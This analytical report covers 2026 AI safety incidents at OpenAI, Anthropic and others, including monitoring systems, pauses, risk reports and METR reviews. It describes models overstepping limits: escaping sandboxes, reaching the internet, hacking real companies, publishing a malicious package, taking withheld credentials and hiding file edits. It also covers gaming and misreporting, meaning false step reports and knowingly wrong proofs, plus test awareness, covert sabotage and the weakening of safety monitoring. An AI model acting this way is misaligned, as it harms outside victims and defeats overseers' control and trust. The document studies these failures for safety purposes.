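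4. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false or else pause the work.

The two 30-minute limits add up to an hour. That is a long time for an agent as capable as Astra, but much shorter than the weeks between the first notes on the agents' message board and the end of the July tests.

The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so a follower that skips it can do about a fifth more work on the same computers. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, precautions likewise slow a team down. OpenAI accepted this slowdown while it was level with Anthropic or nearly so.

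Monitoring limits what a badly behaved model can do without making it behave better. In the July newsletter *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised OpenAI for having earlier paused internal use of a model to build safeguards, and for describing this in detail. But he argued that a model has the most classic alignment failure of all if it gets around its instructions whenever this is feasible and helps it finish a task. In his view, adding safeguards, the remedy OpenAI implied, does not fix that failure.

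OpenAI's August measures partly address this objection. The company improved the models that score behaviour in training to penalise unsafe conduct in more kinds of task. It also trained its systems to be more honest about what they had done, and tried to make them exploit weak tests less often. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these changes affect the underlying tendency, and OpenAI's chief scientist soon wrote that the company itself has trouble telling.

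### Why the checks are getting weaker

On 6 September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The statement covered his own company, where he had been in charge of much of this work.

His reasoning starts from how developers make these systems. Training repeats a simple optimisation step on an enormous scale, and researchers study the result from outside, much as neuroscientists study a brain. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI and get harder to interpret as the models improve. Training also tends to improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so it is increasingly hard to say how capable a model is.

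Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether a system tries to do what it is asked) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new). He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, because a more capable system works in situations less like those it trained on and has to behave well there whether or not it believes people are watching.

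Developers rely on two methods, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each. The first is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI judging it against a written document. This works well on average, but only as far as the training covers the situations the model meets. The agents in the Hugging Face breach refrained from manipulating people, as they had been trained to, but they broke into computers, which went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second is to choose training text that gives a model a good character. Enough later training on very hard objectives can undo this, because the model learns to bend its well-meaning thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. Agent-3 in *AI 2027* goes wrong in much the same way.

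Nobody has a good theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so he considers the ability to check a model arguably more important than the methods for aligning it. OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company rewards the results of that reasoning but tries never to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so a model gains nothing by hiding a bad intention there. If trainers graded the reasoning too, the model could learn to write reasoning that pleases them. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, the first reasoning model it sold, partly to protect the reasoning from that pressure.

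OpenAI's tests suggest that this check is becoming less reliable with models of Astra's class. Pachocki gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and use of tools. Trainers have to supervise many of these, so the line between what they grade and what they leave alone has blurred.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
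- Models have become much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all, which leaves more of their ability out of sight.

Scientists at Anthropic and elsewhere had already found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out in August. Pachocki told reporters then that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to limit it. A commentary on his essay, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, calls Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. It also raises the possibility of a race to the bottom, in which companies give up readable reasoning because they think their rivals have done so.

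Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with detectors that look inside the network, as the new monitoring system does in its first stage. OpenBrain has such detectors in *AI 2027*, and they pick up thoughts of deception but don't prove anything. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which he credits to methods OpenAI had been developing for a long time. So OpenAI's methods are improving while its main way of checking them gets worse. If that continues, OpenAI could have a safer model but less evidence that it is safer.

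### The escape of 20 September

Two weeks after the essay, an unreleased research model was doing a search task in training. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, not the live internet, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. By Kahn's account, this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new controls. Those controls were partly meant to prevent any single compromise from letting a model reach the internet.

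According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

| | July 2026 | 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the alert that exposed the problem | 12 days after testing resumed | About 15 minutes |
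| Time from that alert until staff began to stop the work | About 5½ hours | About 2½ hours |
| Main effect outside OpenAI | Agents took over Hugging Face servers | An agent questioned a public chatbot |

Detection was more than a thousand times faster than in July, while the response was only about twice as fast. The September escape may have been easier to spot, since monitors had a clear rule to enforce and one run to watch. Still, an alert in minutes is a large improvement, and OpenAI had built the safeguards that produced it in about two months.

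The slow response is harder to excuse. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes. The alert had been acknowledged and the escape was real, but the run continued for about two hours past that limit. Staff may have acted more slowly because they expected the automatic shutdown to stop the run.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, a structured argument from evidence that it was safe enough to go ahead. According to the company's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but having two layers helped because monitoring worked and revealed the failure. Neither layer could stop a model that had already reached the internet,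 however, and the mechanism that should have done so also failed.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then halted all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It announced this on 25 September, while the halt was still in force. It also decided to start again with further improvements to alignment rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

That decision bears on the fourth premise, that a faulty system can pass its fault to the next one. OpenAI did not stop training Internal Model 1 when a team saw agents going online in May, but this time it discarded the model. A new run using mostly the same methods could develop the same fault, but would not inherit it from the discarded model.

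### Training without the internet

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, in environments with no internet connection, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Three days earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

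*Managing frontier AI risk* describes the separate safeguards that OpenAI had settled on by November for research, use by staff and release to customers. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research OpenAI keeps it in a sealed environment, which the company's strongest models continually search for weaknesses. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that a central mechanism can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

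The events of 19 July suggest how much a 35-second stop could help. In the five and a half hours between the alert that day and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, or nearly three a minute. At that rate, an agent would read about 480 before staff stopped it on September's timetable. If detection still took 15 minutes but the 35-second stop began immediately afterwards, the agent would read about 45, nearly all of them before the alert. Once a company can stop a model this quickly, the time it takes to notice a problem and decide whether to stop the model matters most.

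Cutting off internet access protects outsiders such as Hugging Face more than it protects OpenAI, whose research network the agents also attacked in July. Two other August measures matter more for protecting OpenAI's own network. The company set out to isolate untrusted jobs from its other internal networks as well as from the internet, and to reduce the standing permissions that an intruder could gain.

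### What the pauses cost

The two halts together lasted about 25 days. If OpenAI was progressing at twice its earlier speed, as METR estimated Anthropic was, stopping all work for 25 days would have lost it about 50 days of progress at the earlier speed. The actual loss was probably smaller because other research continued, though this estimate doesn't account for the largest run, which stayed on hold for longer than the two-week pause.

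OpenAI voluntarily accepted this loss even though it had a close rival, which counts against the idea that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. It also switched off its most capable models for a time, which the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot do.

A pause of the same 25 days would lose much more progress later. At the speed of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, it would lose nearly three and a half years of ordinary progress. A company willing to pause for a few weeks when its research is running at double speed may be unwilling to do so when that would set it back by years.

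### The argument for continuing

Pachocki did not conclude that OpenAI should stop. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Models are becoming better than any human at breaking into computer systems, and before long agents will be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. People will also deliberately train agents to do harm, and these may go further than their operators intended. Some agents will pursue their own objectives and get people to work with them through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. New technologies bring other dangers, such as engineered pathogens. Pachocki thinks that only powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new forms of protection.

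In October, OpenAI made a related case to governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI could favour those who protect computer systems, provided they use the models before attackers have equivalent ones.

This is a stronger case for using existing models than for training better ones. Defenders can already use Astra to find and repair flaws so that later attackers cannot use them. Training a much smarter model as well is justified only if attackers will soon have something Astra cannot handle and the smarter model will stay under its developer's control. The first condition is a reasonable assumption, because OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach abilities like those in the July breach soon. The second depends on problems that Pachocki says nobody has solved.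 A model needs access to critical systems to defend them, and a misaligned model with that access would be very well placed to do damage.

He accepts part of this objection, and writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also argues for continuing because advances in safety have usually come together with advances in ability. Training from human feedback made the first AI assistants possible and was also a method of alignment, and researchers could read models' reasoning only once models began to reason in writing. A company that stopped all research on stronger models might therefore stop learning how to control them. This is probably true, but it is a weaker argument against holding back only the biggest runs, since OpenAI used smaller ones in August to study behaviour and test its safeguards.

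OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development, because Pachocki believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. But he doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research. If every leading company holds both views, competition can still lead them all to move faster than any of them would choose for the field.

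He therefore wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce minimum safety standards that every developer must meet to continue development, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns in the meantime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed Dario Amodei's call for developers to slow down. Even that limited agreement helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. For now each company decides for itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

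### Breaches that came to light late

OpenAI reported no new escapes between 20 July and 20 September, after agents had caused dozens of incidents in the spring and early summer. This is probably partly because of better controls and partly because OpenAI had paused much of the work in which agents could have escaped. There may also have been incidents that OpenAI did not report. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to Kahn about this when he wrote. If Transluce is right, OpenAI's monitors either missed a second agent that weekend, or caught it and the company did not say so.

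The worst delay concerned Australia. In June an agent got round the restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. For about three months, the people running the portal had no warning from OpenAI to look for an intruder or close the gap. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", the trade publication Information Age reported in November.

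Either OpenAI overlooked an attack on a government website until September, despite a summer of intensive investigation, or it knew earlier and kept the news from the victim. In both cases, being a leading developer did not help it protect the people its agents had affected.

In another case, OpenAI did know that its agents had written to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective traced about 17,000 of the agents' posts to a German software developers' wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

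OpenAI has since disclosed incidents sooner and more openly. It published its account of the 20 September escape within five days, before anyone outside the company had exposed it. The same day, it released other reports, including one on a model that posted a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof. These disclosures let less advanced developers learn from OpenAI's near misses, which they could not do in June.

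The September escape also made OpenAI more dependent on its monitors, because they were the part of the safety case that worked. In October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

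## Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its claim of low risk

OpenAI extended its monitoring to hacking tests only after its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer that takes such precautions earlier, and its strategy depends on the view that it is good for a careful company to lead. That view had a well-documented test in early 2026, when Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at hacking and long engineering tasks.

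### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models while warning that such models are dangerous. It argues that researchers need frontier models to study their dangers, because some of those dangers do not appear in weaker models. It also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company should lead instead of a careless one.

Dario Amodei defended the strategy in October 2026 in a long reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry. He says he has repeatedly learned that this works far better from the frontier. He lists things Anthropic did in the past year at a cost to its business, including delaying Mythos, filtering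 its models strictly against biological misuse and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The Mythos delay supports his case, because a company behind the frontier would not have had such a model to delay.

Calvin also lists evidence to the contrary, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place." He objects to the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, because it drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. A newer framework that supplements the policy has no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei regards the computing deals as ordinary business and defends the policy changes as necessary flexibility, but he concedes that Anthropic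 handled the remark about second place badly.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building it earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that he and others there do worry about this, and that he puts the chance above 10% within the next decade.

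Coxon made no distinction between the two companies, and it is hard to draw one from the argument for a careful leader, because any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use it. Pachocki argues that people will need powerful, aligned models for defence, and he directs OpenAI's research towards whatever will keep the company at the frontier. If several companies reason this way, each gives the others a reason to hurry. The argument is sound only for a company that notices more, and gives up more, than whichever company would lead in its place. Outsiders can partly check whether a company does, and Anthropic has published more about Mythos Preview than about any other case.

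### Twenty-four hours of testing

Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026. With earlier models, staff could start using a version as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Those early versions could act as coding agents inside the company, sometimes in a mode where software approves their actions instead of a person.

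Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that Anthropic added a step, which it describes in the model's system card, a long document on a model's abilities and tests. For 24 hours Anthropic let only a small group use the model and kept it away from ordinary work as an agent. Meanwhile, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Among other things, they:

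- had an automated auditor put the model through many simulated situations, including some in which they suppressed the internal signs that it had recognised a test
- checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measured how much it could work out without writing any reasoning down
- replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents
- tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

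Tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed no evidence of consistent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal the weights or the keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about malicious instructions in its setup. But it was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it, and it could do much more reasoning without writing anything. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

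The specialists recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leaders agreed. They relied on the model's apparent lack of bad intentions just as it had become better able to hide such intentions.

### What the review missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of the model at work. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one test, it shut down every user's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time it put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases it searched the memory of running programs for login details and obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. It also found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and made sure the edits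 would not appear in the project's history.

In the best-known incident, a simulated user in a test told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and the model did not show that it could reach the weights.

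Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions of Claude Mythos Preview were when it first let staff use them. Its automated auditor has difficulty imitating the hours-long sessions on networked computers in which the worst behaviour occurred. A small group of testers also produces less varied use than a whole company does, and a 24-hour deadline encourages them to look for obvious failures.

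The behaviour was also rare. If it appears in a fraction *p* of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* transcripts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The last column of the table applies this formula to the rates in the system card.

| Behaviour, mostly in early versions | How often Anthropic saw it | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of one example |
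|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access within a training task | About 0.2% of training episodes | 1,500 |
| Trying to reach the internet in training despite restrictions | About 0.05% of training episodes | 6,000 |
| Succeeding in reaching it | About 0.01% of training episodes | 30,000 |
| Trying to get round restrictions in internal use | Under 0.01% of completions | More than 30,000 |
| Concealing an action it appeared to recognise as forbidden | Under 0.001% of interactions | More than 300,000 |
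| Clear dishonesty in internal use | Under 0.0002% of completions | More than 1.5 million |

Software can screen a few hundred thousand transcripts quickly, but someone has to produce them first. The transcripts must also resemble real work closely enough for the behaviour to appear at its usual rate, and Anthropic found that the review's transcripts did not. Only heavy use by staff supplied enough realistic ones, so the company had to expose itself to the rarest and worst failures to learn about them.

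The method the model used to get past network restrictions in those rare training episodes was an early hint, since it matched the one in the sandbox escape. Anthropic saw this kind of cheating but could not tell how far it would carry over to real use. OpenAI was in a similar position with IM1 a few months later, and its monitors did not cover the tests in which the answer emerged.

Anthropic did better than OpenAI here, as the opposing view predicts a careful leader would. Its monitors covered internal use and found the incidents, and it changed the model's training several times in response. It described the incidents in the system card about six weeks after the first internal release, without being forced to by an outside victim. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before deployment cannot be the main means of control, and that developers should release models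 in stages, monitor them in use and keep renewing their permission to operate. These steps would shorten the time a dangerous model goes unnoticed inside a company, but staff would still be the first to encounter it.

### Learning from failures

Some researchers think learning this way is enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to suffice. He argues that alignment is easier than people feared because developers can fail at it many times and learn from each failure. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says the company can develop its safeguards step by step alongside its models. For example, Anthropic saw no severe incidents of the earlier kind with the final version of Mythos Preview, though the model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

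Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on progress staying smooth, so that no new model gains a decisive strategic advantage before people can correct it. Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet, and he does not assume this will last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Neither Leike nor Hubinger presented Anthropic's success with weaker models as proof that the same methods would work on much stronger ones.

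### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In the system card, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it can measure, but says the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

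A more capable model does more harm when it acts badly, particularly if it is good at hacking. It also tends to choose methods that an ordinary user would not think of, which makes its work harder to check. Because it usually succeeds, people give it more freedom and supervise it less. Expected harm is the number of uses, times the chance that each use goes wrong, times the damage when it does. If a new model goes wrong half as often per use, but staff use it twice as much and each failure does three times the damage, expected harm triples.

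The Institute for Security and Technology objects to the comparison because a climber chooses a guide and a mountain, whereas most people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane, with the AI as its engine. This is a good point about who accepts the risk, though it does not affect the calculation. It applies strongly to internal use, since outsiders have no say in what a company runs on its own computers.

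Two of the three factors in that calculation depend partly on the company's decisions. Anthropic found Mythos Preview so reliable that it used the model widely, often with broader permissions and less human checking than earlier models had. If it had kept the earlier permissions and level of checking, the improvement in alignment would have lowered the risk more. A company that gives its models more autonomy each time their behaviour improves can get steadily better at alignment while its exposure grows. Anthropic gave outside users stricter advice, urging them not to deploy the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

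### What test awareness does to a test

The evidence that Mythos Preview is well aligned comes largely from tests, and the model often recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that it did so in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic used a new method that examines the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, so the figure includes cases where the model wrote nothing about being in a test. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether test awareness is rising.

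Anthropic thinks 29% is low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably complete picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations. Whether this is right depends partly on how often the model suspects the tests on each subject. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 29% of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.71% of them, a small underestimate. If it suspects 95% of the tests on one subject, they will see misbehaviour in 0.05% of those and underestimate the danger there twentyfold.

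The average therefore matters less than how often the model suspects a test in the most important scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that awareness of being tested rose sharply in tests of resisting shutdown, in highly autonomous tasks, and in ordinary work where the model came across unethical conduct. A loss of control might begin in these situations. A model that considers whether it is being tested will not necessarily behave differently as a result, but testers cannot rule this out from its behaviour in the test.

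One way around the problem is to suppress the internal signs of test awareness, as the 24-hour review did, and see whether the model then behaves worse. This comparison is only as good as researchers' ability to find the relevant activity inside the model.

When the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview an ordinary research task, the model did not sabotage it. The institute then gave the model records in which an AI system had already taken some steps towards sabotage, and asked it to continue the work. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as earlier models did, covertly in most of those cases. This could happen inside a company, because a developer's agents often take over work that other agents have begun. OpenAI's agents behaved somewhat similarly in July, when one that had hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another posted "GO".

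In a few training episodes, Anthropic found signs inside Mythos Preview that it was considering how a grader would score its work, and in one case how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also reports a training accident that may have affected how Mythos Preview and other recent models use that reasoning. One heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's later report, describes models' reasoning as exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". OpenAI tries to avoid such pressure.

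### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's (2026) risk assessment, published alongside Mythos Preview on 7 April, rated the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for earlier models. By August, Anthropic had raised the rating for its models to "low", citing recent security incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new assessment covered Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful and which Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic was not slowing its development overall.

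Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims, which in simpler words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that it does not know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
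5. Anthropic's safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe arising from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe arising from unknown misalignment that affects a model everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody builds into a model on purpose is low.

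The sixth claim is the weakest, and it covers the kind of system the opening argument is about, a model that is misaligned everywhere and hides it. Anthropic relies mainly on the arguments that such a model is unlikely and that it could not do much without someone noticing.

Anthropic gives four reasons why such a model is improbable: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, its review of how it trained these models, and its tests of the finished models. It concedes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from testing. It also concedes that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken the comparison with earlier models. The four reasons are less independent than they look, because a model good at hiding its intentions could undermine several at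 once. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may help find errors but gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts Claude.

### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

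Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing. METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions. METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish, which gave it a reason to soften its criticism, so the criticism is probably not exaggerated.

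If METR is right, the claim of low risk rested on the models' limited abilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's methods have missed a serious misalignment, and a 1% chance that a model with this fault could cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 0.05%. If the model's successors are capable enough to raise the 1% to 40%, the combined risk becomes 2%, which is 40 times higher, even though the developer's methods are as good as before. To keep the risk where it was, the developer would have to cut the chance of a missed fault from 5% to about one in 800, and it would need tests that could show the chance was that low.

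The protection from models' limited abilities has weakened quickly. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because its abilities were limited. In outside tests before its release, Mythos Preview took over a weakly defended simulated company network but could not find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. By December, an OpenAI model was taking over a hardened network every time it completed the test.

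METR also reviewed the part of the August report on AI systems automating research, this time with more access, and its conclusions were similarly mixed. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

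The leader is the first to outgrow this protection. A follower whose best system is a year behind Anthropic's can still rely on it, and has another year to develop better methods or copy them. Anthropic has to rely sooner on safeguards and alignment training, in which METR had less confidence. The third premise of the opening argument therefore has support from evaluators who reviewed a leading company's evidence and agreed with its conclusion.

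Mowshowitz thinks that how to judge Anthropic depends on how hard the problem is. If it mainly needs well-run operations and people who care about safety, the company has faults that it can fix. If it needs much more than that, the outlook is grim for every developer. Some of METR's objections concern fixable faults, and others concern harder problems. Better staffing and engineering could strengthen weak monitoring, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has improved its models or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

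### Access without full publication

Anthropic had loosened the conditions for outside review a few days before METR's October verdict appeared. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic would have no veto over what they published about risk. This answers the complaint that reviewers had only a document to go on, but it is still unclear whether anyone, inside or outside the company, has methods that would detect a higher risk.

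Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and it heavily redacted METR's November assessment of its research. A company that fears a race has good reason not to speed up other developers, but Anthropic's strategy also requires those developers to learn from it. Cotra writes that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly through published documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally hard, and that these documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. A trailing developer could read a full account of the 24-hour review and what it missed, but if it copied Anthropic's monitoring from the public report, it would not know about the examples that made METR trust that monitoring less.

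## Similar breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba

What Anthropic publishes can help a company that is months behind, unless that company runs into the same trouble before Anthropic publishes. In 2026 several developers had similar breaches within months of one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hired Irregular, a firm that tests how well new models can hack. Some of Irregular's test environments were accidentally left connected to the internet, and models from all three companies used the connection to break into real systems.

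### A search set off by another company's breach

Anthropic started looking for similar breaches on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all hacking tests on the first day of the review, and by the second day they had found three incidents, spread over six runs. The earliest dated from April, so the company had missed it for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the incidents either.

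The news then passed from one organisation to the next:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the three victims |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that OpenAI's models also broke into a real site |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents |
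| 4 August | OpenAI discloses the breach in Irregular's tests |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a similar breach |
| August | Anthropic finds a fourth incident, from January |

OpenAI, which had prompted the search, learned from it about another breach by its own models. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had mistaken a real website for the fictional target of its test, broken into it, and then found and used login details for the site.

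Anthropic's count also rose, to four incidents in seven runs, involving four different models. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a batch that the first search had missed, which contained the January incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Anthropic reported in early September that this turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

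### Three models that carried on and one that stopped

In each test the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said, wrongly, that it had no internet access, and they did not say which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the data on its intended target, and in four runs it found a real company with nearly the same name. Each time, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later replayed one of these runs and paused it to question the model. The model agreed that the company was real in 89% of its answers, and in 75% it said that it had permission to be there. When staff added a notice to the site forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model touched the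 site fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading.

Claude Mythos 5 went further and published a malicious software package in a public registry used by programmers worldwide, expecting its fictional target to install it. Early on, it wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The registry removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware, so ordinary users were probably not harmed.

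Anthropic tested how sincerely the model believed it was in a simulation. Staff showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and those copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged this only three times, or about 1% of the time. Staff also replayed the moment the model settled on its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It then mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when told outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet.

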